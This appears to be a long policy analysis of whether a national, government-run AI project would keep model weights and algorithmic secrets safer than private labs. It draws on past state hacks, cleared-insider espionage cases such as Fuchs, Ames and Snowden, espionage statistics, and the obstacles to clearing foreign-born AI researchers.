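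On December 4, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely broken into several government systems, including "sensitive networks" used by the CIA and the FBI. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes the report, which attributes the attacks to an advanced AI hacking tool. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) identifies the tool as ARTEX and also lists the Department of Agriculture as a victim. "Sensitive" is not a classification level, so the phrase leaves unclear whether the hackers reached classified material.

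The NSA's loss of its hacking tools is the breach most like a theft of model weights, because others could use the tools immediately. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. One tool, EternalBlue, let hackers break into Windows computers. Within months of its release, North Korean hackers had built it into WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russian military hackers had built it into NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars of damage.

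The NSA has never explained the loss. The dates on the files suggest that it happened in 2013, about three years before anyone published them. Reuters reported that investigators were examining whether an NSA operative had left the tools on an outside computer during an operation and Russian hackers had found them there. If an insider took them instead, the case is similar to Snowden's.

### Technology firms

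In December 2009 Google discovered that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of human rights activists. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies. The hackers wanted to know where Google kept the source code for its login system and which engineers worked on it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major breaches for the federal government.

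Google afterwards rebuilt its internal security so that it no longer trusted a computer just for being on the company network. The House committee recommended this "zero trust" approach to federal agencies in 2016, and in 2021 the White House ordered agencies to plan for it.

Storm-0558, a Chinese group that investigators link to Operation Aurora, broke into Microsoft's email service in May 2023. It had obtained a signing key, which let it forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only on consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers open government and corporate mailboxes too. They read the email of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

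The State Department noticed the break-in about a month after it happened, before Microsoft did, using an alert it had built with a premium logging service bought from Microsoft. The Commerce Department learned that it was a victim only when Microsoft told it a week later. Microsoft examined 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, but still did not know when the board finished its review in March 2024. Its public explanation had been wrong for six months. The board found that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked.

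Russia's foreign intelligence service, which also carried out the SolarWinds hack, broke into Microsoft's systems in late November 2023. It guessed the password of an old test account that had no two-factor authentication, then used that access to reach senior executives' email. Microsoft noticed in January 2024 and later found that the hackers had also reached some of its source code. The stolen email included messages to and from federal agencies, and CISA ordered the affected agencies to reset exposed passwords.

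In August 2025, F5, an American company whose equipment directs traffic on large networks, including the government's, discovered that state hackers had been inside its systems for a long time. The hackers had taken source code for its main product and details of flaws it had not yet fixed.

The only confirmed breach at a frontier lab was smaller. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its AI, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and told its staff but not the public or the FBI. The case provides little evidence about defenses against states, but it shows that a lab can lose algorithmic secrets without losing any weights.

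### The cases side by side

| Case | Attacker | Way in | Time to detection | Main loss | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | Hackers believed to be Chinese | Contractor's login | 11 months | Clearance files on 21.5 million people | House committee: preventable |
| NSA tools, 2013–17 | Unknown, perhaps Russian | Unknown | Unknown | Working hacking tools | No public finding |
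| Treasury, 2024 | Chinese state hackers | Supplier's stolen key | About 3 months | Unclassified documents | Treasury: "major incident" |
| NNSA and other agencies, 2025 | Two Chinese state groups and others | SharePoint flaws | About 11 days | No known classified data | No public inquiry |
| Energy Department laboratories, 2024 | Chinese front company | Ivanti flaws | Unclear | Unclear | FBI affidavit; officials later retreated |
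| CIA, FBI and Agriculture, 2026 | Probably Chinese hackers | AI hacking tool | Unclear | Unclear | None so far |
| Google, 2009–10 | Hackers in China | Browser flaw | Unclear | Intellectual property | No public inquiry |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Chinese state hackers | Stolen signing key | About 1 month, by a customer | Email of senior officials | Review board: preventable |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russian foreign intelligence | Guessed password | About 7 weeks | Executives' email, source code | CISA emergency order |
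| F5, 2025 | State hackers | Unclear | Long, length unclear | Source code, unfixed flaws | CISA emergency order |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Apparently a private individual | Unclear | Unclear | Details of AI designs | None |

The table favors neither side. Agencies and firms made similar mistakes. OPM had not turned on two-factor authentication, and Microsoft had not turned it on for an old test account. Each side also depended on the other to notice a breach. A supplier alerted the Treasury, and the State Department alerted Microsoft.

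Some of these attacks took skill, but as far as anyone knows, none was the kind of top-priority operation that SL5 is meant to stop. They show that neither agencies nor firms reliably keep ordinary state espionage out of their office systems, but not how either would do against an intelligence service that had made the theft its first priority, as Aschenbrenner expects for AI.

### Why the count cannot decide the question

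The table omits breaches that nobody detected or made public. Outsiders had the NSA's tools for about three years before the public knew. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of them since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. A short list of breaches can therefore mean strong defenses or poor detection. This also applies to the labs, since Harris and Harris's sources described regular thefts of weights that no lab has confirmed.

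Agencies and firms also disclose breaches under different rules. Federal agencies must report major incidents to Congress, and the Treasury counts any intrusion by a state group as major. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose serious breaches promptly since December 2023, but the Justice Department can grant a delay, as it did for F5. Private companies have more freedom to keep quiet, as OpenAI did. Google was the only one of Operation Aurora's many victims that both confirmed the attack and publicly blamed China. Classified networks have the fewest public disclosures.

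Official scrutiny of breaches has also been uneven. Congress examined the Office of Personnel Management for a year and the Cyber Safety Review Board questioned Microsoft for months, so those two look worse than victims nobody investigated. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, which removed the body most likely to publish findings on later breaches.

Nobody knows how many attacks failed. An agency that suffers 10 breaches in 10,000 serious attempts is better defended than a firm that suffers 2 in 100, but the public sees only the number of breaches. It isn't even clear what to count as an attempt. One front company's scanning tool ran more than two million scans and attacks on a single day in 2024. Many intrusions come from freelancers who break in wherever they can and look for a buyer afterwards. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged government customers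 between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Opportunistic hacking of this kind finds poorly defended targets, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a state wants one particular file.

Finally, government systems often run on the same companies' products. Hackers took Treasury documents through BeyondTrust, breached the NNSA through SharePoint, and stole State Department email because Microsoft had lost a key. The government looks much worse than the firms if the comparison counts whose data was taken, but several of its losses become the firms' if it counts whose mistake let the hackers in. Aschenbrenner fairly cites government email hosted by Microsoft as evidence that private companies can't stop state hackers, but it is also evidence that the government chose to rely on one of those companies.

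A project built on commercial software would have the same problem. The intruders breached the Kansas City plant on July 18, a day before Microsoft released its full fix, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant*. The plant's owner could not have installed that fix in time, but it could have kept the server off the internet.

### Ordinary and classified networks

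Comparing the government's own networks with one another is more useful. Most of the agency losses in the table came from internet-connected systems used for everyday office work. Classified networks are physically or cryptographically separate from the internet, and the public record contains far fewer remote intrusions into them.

At the Kansas City plant, which Honeywell runs for the NNSA, hackers reached part of the office network but apparently not the systems that control production, which were probably air-gapped. Likewise, the attack on the NNSA itself exposed no classified or sensitive data, according to press accounts that Quartz summarizes. The two Kansas City networks had the same owner and operator, so ownership can't explain why one fared better. Separation from the internet probably does, although the hackers may never have tried to reach the production systems.

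Still, people have carried malware across air gaps. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread through both classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the breach in 2010. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of American military computers to that point. The Pentagon took more than a year to clean its systems.

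Aschenbrenner's list of what states can do includes breaking into "an airgapped atomic weapons program", presumably a reference to Stuxnet. This computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Sabotage of this kind only requires getting malware into a network, while theft also requires getting data out. Someone could use the flash drive that brought the malware in to remove a training method far more easily than a model's weights.

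Classified networks have a better breach record, but it is unclear how much of the difference is real. Officials have reason to hide a serious breach, and the 2008 breach took two years to become public in any detail. Still, classified networks lack the main route that remote hackers use, so they are probably considerably harder to steal from remotely, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

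### Who would have to run a national project

A government project on ordinary agency networks would probably be no safer than today's labs, and might be less safe than Google. The case for government control depends on using the people and systems that protect classified work. In practice, the likely candidates are the NNSA and the contractors who run its laboratories, the NSA, and defense companies that already operate classified networks. The choice would matter a great deal, because "government" covers both OPM and the designers of nuclear weapons. Even the best-qualified agency could lose its secrets, as the NSA did when the Shadow Brokers obtained its hacking tools.

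This evidence supports classified working conditions more than government ownership, since private arms companies already work under such conditions.

The classified side would also have to include far more than the model weights. The information stolen from OpenAI in 2023 came from a discussion forum, and a project that air-gapped its models but let researchers talk on ordinary office software would remain open to the same kind of theft. It would need to protect its personnel records too, because a list of staff with their debts and family ties would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach.

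No government is known to have trained a frontier model on a classified network, though Los Alamos runs finished models on one. Each delivery of training data would be another chance for a breach like the one in 2008, so the good record of existing classified systems might not carry over to training.

Moving the labs into such a project could bring intruders along. In 2020 Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and gave one of its engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's computer, and the group used it in 2021 to enter Microsoft's network. A national project that absorbed several labs would face the same risk with thousands of machines and accounts, and the risk would be greater if Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence is already inside the labs. The project would have to treat everything it brought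 over as compromised, and perhaps rebuild its software from reviewed code on new machines.

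## Leaks by cleared insiders

Hackers probably steal less from classified networks than from ordinary ones, but people authorized to use classified networks have caused some of the government's worst losses. A national AI project would rely heavily on clearing its staff, so it matters how often cleared people have betrayed secrets and what they took.

### How clearance is supposed to work

After the background investigation, officials decide whether to trust the applicant, a step called adjudication. The last step in RAND's outline of the process is enrollment in continuous vetting, automated searches of public and government records for signs of trouble, such as an arrest. The government also used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but it ended that practice in June 2026, with few exceptions, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*, an official progress report.

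The other safeguards are the need-to-know rule and the threat of prison. Insiders have got past every one of them.

| Insider | Position | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist on the British team at Los Alamos | About eight years, two of them at Los Alamos | Decoded Soviet cables | 14 years |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | From late 1944 | Decoded Soviet cables | Never charged |
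| Aldrich Ames | CIA counterintelligence officer | Almost nine years, to 1994 | Bank deposits that matched his meetings with Soviet officials | Life |
| Edward Snowden | Contractor running computers for the NSA | Under a year, to 2013 | He announced it | Lives in Russia |
| Joshua Schulte (Vault 7) | CIA programmer | Copied files in 2016, unnoticed for 11 months | WikiLeaks published them | 40 years, partly for other crimes |
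| Jack Teixeira | Computer technician, Air National Guard | Over a year, to 2023 | Documents spread from his online chat group | 15 years |
| Nathan Laatsch | Computer specialist, Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | About two months in 2025 | Tip to the FBI | Charged in 2025 |

### Where each safeguard failed

The background check on Fuchs failed because the Americans left it to the British. According to AI Frontiers, the FBI checked everyone on the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. But Britain vouched for its own scientists, even though its security service had a German report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist. Hall arrived from Harvard at 18 and offered to help the Soviet Union only after he had started work, so a check beforehand could have found little.

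Other spies took their jobs in order to spy. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she became the DIA's top analyst on Cuba. She spied for 17 years, and her Cuban trainers prepared her for polygraph tests. Cuba told Kendall Myers to find a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department and spied with his wife for 30 years.

Need-to-know rules failed to limit what Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira could reach, because their technical access was far wider than the subjects they worked on. Teixeira's job was to keep a network running, which didn't require him to read intelligence reports about the war in Ukraine. An internal CIA review after the Vault 7 leak found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. A frontier lab has many engineers in a similar position, since somebody has to maintain the machines that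 hold the model weights.

After granting clearances, agencies have missed warning signs or failed to act on them. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying and paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary. Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who gave secrets to a Chinese girlfriend, had to report his foreign contacts, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name.

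Automated checks might have flagged Ames's money, but they would have been much less useful against Bishop. Someone also has to follow up on the alerts, and the agency that runs the checks has had trouble reaching some of the people who triggered them, according to ExecutiveGov.

The threat of prison presumably deters some people, though nobody can count them. If the charges are true, it did not stop Laatsch, who had unusually good reason to know the risks because he worked in the DIA division that looks for insider threats. Prosecutors said he copied secrets by hand onto a notepad and carried the pages out in his clothing, intending to give them to a friendly foreign government, which they did not name.

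None of the seven cases came to light through a routine check. American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall by reading Soviet messages, and the FBI found Robert Hanssen, a Russian spy in its own ranks, by buying his file from a former Soviet intelligence officer. The FBI and NSA could use the same methods to find spies in a private lab.

### What the Manhattan Project lost

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions and the method of implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Hall independently reported on implosion, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. Their first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

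Historians mostly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet bomb, thought that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. The secrets didn't save more time partly because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Its physicists also had to repeat much of the work to make sure the information wasn't a trick.

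A loss of that size would matter a great deal in AI. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. A thief with enough chips might also gain more than the Soviet Union did, because it could use a stolen training method without first building anything like a plutonium plant. A thief short of chips would still have to get them, much as the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium.

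The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan, but despite fences, censored mail and military police, it failed to keep them from the Soviet Union, the most important rival after the war.

### How often cleared people spy, and why

The best systematic evidence comes from a Defense Department research center that has kept a database of American spies for decades. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Herbig used public sources and included some people who were never convicted, such as defectors and suspects who killed themselves before trial.

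Herbig divided them into three groups by when they began. Money was the most common motive in every group, but it was the sole or main motive for 63 percent of those who began in the 1980s and only 37 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. In the latest group, loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common, at 35 percent, and 68 percent received no payment.

That change makes financial checks less effective. A search for debts or sudden wealth is more likely to find someone like Ames than someone who spies out of conviction and takes no money. Investigators can look for foreign ties, but these are poor evidence of disloyalty, and screening for them could exclude many of the researchers at AI labs.

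In the latest group, 59 percent volunteered and the rest were recruited. A foreign intelligence service therefore doesn't always have to find someone in a lab who is willing to leak, because that person may volunteer.

How long they lasted varied widely:

| Length of spying | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Under 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
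| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers heartening. Some of the decline may not be real, because a spy who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 could not appear in the data. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes for Cuba, began spying in 1983, and the public learned of it only in 2013. Even in the latest group, about seven in ten of those who passed anything did so for at least a year.

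These numbers are small compared with the number of people who hold clearances. In December 2024 the head of the agency that vets clearance holders told reporters that it had roughly four million of them under continuous vetting, according to Defense One (2025). ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) reports an official count for fiscal year 2019 of 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information and 2.9 million who had it. All such figures are approximate. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 28 official statistics on the cleared population at seven agencies and found that half were inaccurate and more than a third were incomplete.

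At least 37 people in Herbig's latest group held a clearance when they began offending. That is about one known offender over 26 years for every 100,000 people who hold a clearance today. On that figure alone, a national project with a few thousand cleared staff could expect to go decades without a spy.

The rate of known espionage at Los Alamos was higher than the average among today's clearance holders. Historians have identified at least four Soviet spies among the laboratory's few thousand staff in the 1940s, or about one in a thousand within three years. The comparison isn't quite fair, since vetting was hurried, the Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and decoded cables exposed spies who might otherwise have stayed hidden. But most of today's clearance holders know nothing that a foreign service would take great risks to get. The staff of a national AI project would be much more like the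 physicists of Los Alamos, so the low average rate is a poor guide to how many of them would spy.

### Linwei Ding and the trading firms

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he was setting up his own AI company in China and told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

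Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. Google didn't find the uploads until around the end of 2023, about 19 months after the first, when it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a company. An air-gapped network would have blocked the uploads, but he could still have written things down.

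A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer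 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is evidence that one engineer could take a great deal from Google unnoticed for over a year. It is weak evidence that Chinese intelligence runs agents in American labs, though people sometimes cite it to support that claim.

Teixeira's sentence also shows what classification would add. He got 15 years for leaking documents to show off to friends online, and the law he broke didn't require prosecutors to prove that he meant to help a foreign government. But even the offenders in Herbig's study often got shorter sentences. In the most recent group, 42 percent received between one and five years.

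Aschenbrenner cited Jane Street and other trading firms as private firms that keep secrets without clearances, based on what several people had told him. But in April 2024, two months before he published, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, for allegedly taking a valuable options strategy with them. The parties settled that December. Trading firms may still keep secrets better than AI labs do, but they can pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more. California, where several of the leading labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements of that kind.

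### Stealing a file and remembering an idea

After Snowden's leak, the NSA began to treat every employee as a possible risk. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that the agency monitored staff extensively for unusual behavior. Two authorized people must now approve decisions that involve sensitive data or high-risk tasks, and independent auditors check for rule violations.

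The changes took time to work. In 2016 the FBI found that Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA, had taken home about 50 terabytes of government data over some 20 years. The Pentagon's inspector general reported the same year that the NSA had not fully carried out its new controls on staff with special access.

Two-person approval is meant to stop insiders like Snowden or Schulte, who used administrator powers to copy files in bulk. It should work well for model weights, because a lone engineer couldn't export them without a colleague's agreement. The size of the file offers little protection unless the lab also limits outgoing data. The CIA estimated in its review that the Vault 7 thief might have taken as much as 34 terabytes, several times the size of a frontier model's weights.

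The rule can fail if two insiders work together. Friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 recruited spies in Herbig's latest group, so a spy might be able to recruit the colleague who holds the second key. Recruiting a colleague is still much harder than acting alone.

The same controls do little to stop insiders from passing on what they remember. Ronald Pelton left the NSA in 1979, went bankrupt and sold the Soviet Union what he remembered, including an American tap on an undersea military cable. He took no documents, and the FBI identified him about five years later only because a Soviet defector gave it a lead. Of the 62 people in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began, 10 relied on their memory of classified information. Myers, who had a clearance, memorized some documents at work and took notes on others.

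Like the secrets Pelton sold, many algorithmic secrets can be carried out in someone's memory. The person who passes them on may not be a spy, since AI researchers change employers often and can't forget what they know. The controls that matter for such secrets are therefore those on who learns them. Aschenbrenner thinks probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any given breakthrough, though more need the general idea. A lab could vet and monitor a group that size closely, and could use document access logs to spot people reading outside their own work.

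A departing researcher can't memorize the longest methods in full, so they could take the idea but would have to rewrite the code. That would take a rival with good engineers some time, and AI that writes code well is shortening the delay.

Clearances would add some protection, because a cleared person's duty of secrecy lasts for life. But the authorities can't enforce that duty until they discover a leak, and the Pelton and Hall cases show how hard that is. Although the FBI knew about Hall's spying by the early 1950s, prosecutors never charged him, because their best evidence was secret.

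## Moving AI researchers into cleared, classified programs

Security clearances protect secrets only if the people who know them can get cleared and are willing to work under the rules. Many researchers at the frontier labs are not American citizens and may be ineligible, and the most valuable ones can afford to quit. A national project could therefore lose some of its best people before its security measures took effect.

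### Who works at the labs

Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The labs don't publish their staff's nationalities, so estimates of the foreign share come from insiders or surveys of the wider field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A senior researcher at one lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that "a pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals.

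People often quote a higher figure, that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. It comes from the Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker, which samples researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) note in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that the figure covers researchers worldwide in 2022, and that the tracker uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019, 27 percent had a first degree from China and 31 percent from the United States. A newer version of the tracker, cited by Just Security, puts the worldwide Chinese share at 38 percent for 2024, but it also covers other conferences, so the drop from nearly half may not be real.

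These figures don't show who is a citizen. Someone who graduated from a Beijing university in 2005 may have held an American passport for years. Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of 42 top American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was born in South Africa and has held a Top Secret clearance. The share of lab researchers who are not citizens must be lower than the share born abroad, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

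### Who can get a clearance

Only American citizens can get a full security clearance, so even green card holders are ineligible. A 1995 executive order lets agencies give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access for a specific program. Contractors' staff get this access through a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret.

The order requires that investigators be able to check the last ten years of the person's life, and it limits the person to information that the United States would be willing to release to their own country. A British researcher might meet both conditions. A Chinese citizen could see almost nothing under the second, and American investigators can't interview neighbors in Beijing to satisfy the first. Harris and Harris want the government to expand the program aggressively, but unless these conditions change, expansion would mostly help researchers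 from allied countries.

Waiting for foreign researchers to become citizens before clearing them is too slow for a crash program. Naturalization normally takes five years after getting a green card, and people born in China or India often wait years for the green card itself. Naturalized citizens are eligible for clearances, but officials weigh their foreign relatives and property, so a researcher with parents in Shanghai might still be refused.

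Export law already restricts some work inside the labs by nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the work needs a license, the company must apply for each employee separately and keep them off the work until the license is granted. Citizens of some partner countries are exempt, but Chinese citizens are not. The Commerce Department's June 12, 2026 order to Anthropic went much further, covering the company's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the order on June 30. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

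### Pressure on relatives in China

The strongest reason for treating Chinese researchers differently is that Beijing can threaten their families. Harris and Harris interviewed intelligence professionals who have worked against this kind of coercion. They report that China's Ministry of State Security usually begins with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's medical care or career. If that fails, it can confiscate property, imprison relatives and intimidate the person being pressured, even in the United States.

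A former national security executive said that when a power cut knocked out the internet at Berkeley, Chinese students in one dormitory panicked because they had missed a compulsory check-in. They feared for their families at home, including that a mother could lose her insulin supply.

The story is secondhand, and its sources are anonymous. The method is plausible and the threat is serious, but Harris and Harris don't say how many AI researchers Beijing has approached or how many gave in, so a lab can't judge from their account whether to worry about one researcher in ten or one in a thousand. Officials have also accused innocent people before. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in the years after 2018 collapsed.

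Harris and Harris add that Beijing puts the same pressure on American citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in China. If so, citizenship is a poor test of who is vulnerable. It would admit a naturalized citizen whose parents live in Shanghai but exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto. American arms-export rules have a better test, based on travel, continuing contacts and business ties in certain countries. Just Security recommends that labs adapt it.

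The security concern extends to countries other than China. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that someone had wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with illegal interception, not espionage, and they did not explain in the complaint what the recordings were for. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or source code. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him and every other foreign employee, including those who pose no threat.

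### What exclusion would cost

The Manhattan Project accepted the risk of employing foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year after Italy and the United States went to war. Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to intern the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war refused.

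One of these foreigners, Fuchs, was a spy, but the other three known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, including Theodore Hall, were born in the United States. A ban on foreign-born scientists would have removed Fuchs and much of the laboratory's best talent, but not the other three spies.

The comparison with Chinese researchers is imperfect because Fermi and Bethe had fled the governments they were working against and wanted them to lose. Most Chinese researchers in America came to study, and many still have close ties to China. The wartime record therefore supports hiring foreigners in general more than it supports hiring citizens of the main rival.

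A closer precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech who had worked on American military research during World War II. In 1950 the US government revoked his clearance over suspected communist ties. After five years of restrictions, it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile program.

Most Chinese AI researchers have stayed in the United States when they could. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 top researchers with undergraduate degrees from China who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Losing even a few researchers can matter a great deal, since one of those ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

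The Hoover Institution seems to find the opposite in its study of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers, since most of those who trained in the United States returned to China. But the sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America, because anyone writing papers for DeepSeek is likely to be in China already. A more useful finding is that more than half of the 356 had never held a position outside China, so excluding Chinese citizens from American labs would add to a workforce that China is already training for itself.

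The supply of Chinese researchers to America also seems to be shrinking. Nearly 70 percent of those who earned their first degrees in China were still in China in 2025, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Just Security reports that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, which seems to conflict with this, but its figure may count only those who went to graduate school in America.

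China has had little success in attracting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) counts one researcher who moved the other way for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in America in 2025. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, calls openness the main American advantage. A citizens-only project would give up part of that advantage, though the loss would be smaller if the people it turned away stayed at American universities and companies instead of leaving the country.

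US government laboratories admit Chinese citizens because much of the labs' work is unclassified. But two Republican senators want to restrict this access, citing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). A new government AI project would probably face the same demand from the start.

### How long vetting takes

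Eligible people can wait months for a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the government's background investigations, reported in 2026 that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average. ClearanceJobs breaks this down into 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A first Secret clearance took 197 days.

Other official numbers look better because they measure less:

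| Official figure for Top Secret | Days | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, 2026 | 243 | Nothing, it averages all cases from start to finish |
| Whole government, late 2025 | 205 | The slowest tenth of cases |
| Investigation only, spring 2026 | 60 | The start, the decision and the slowest tenth |

The second and third figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* and *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, respectively. All the figures are approximate. GAO cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence agencies had not recorded their clearance times accurately.

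Security clearances for AI researchers would probably take longer than average, since many have foreign relatives for investigators to ask about. Even an average clearance takes longer than the lead of roughly seven months that jhallard estimated American labs had over Chinese ones in early 2026.

Delays in vetting are easier to fix than ineligibility. The agency had more than 152,000 investigations pending in spring 2026, so it could move a few hundred AI researchers to the front of the queue without delaying others much. About 80 percent of the people the government vets start work on a preliminary decision, although that figure includes many who never see classified information. A project could put researchers on unclassified work while they waited.

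The government could also start vetting researchers before any national project exists. The memorandum that Trump issued on June 5 gave defense, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the purposes include help with vetting staff. If the agencies use these partnerships well, they could vet many of the people a national project would want in advance.

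### Why leaving is easy

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board that had fired Sam Altman resigned. Altman returned within days. Few workforces could make that threat, because few have a rich competitor ready to hire all of them at once.

California's refusal to enforce most noncompete agreements makes it easier for AI researchers to change jobs, and so does their wealth. According to jhallard, a surprising share of core researchers at frontier labs already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so another million matters less to them than interesting problems and a mission they believe in. They can leave over small things. For example, Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google in 2025, wrote publicly that Anthropic's statements about China were part of the reason.

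A government project would also struggle to match AI researchers' pay. The federal scale for most civil servants ends just below $200,000 a year, while Meta offered researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars. A contractor running a site like Los Alamos isn't bound by that scale, but Congress might balk at paying a few hundred people more than the president. Money alone doesn't solve the problem either, since jhallard judged that Meta's new hires had not returned the company to the front of the field by early 2026.

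Location is another obstacle. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Harris and Harris recommend a remote site because spies can hide their equipment more easily in a city. They admit the location would deter some people, but suspect that many of the best would accept it because they see the work as a calling.

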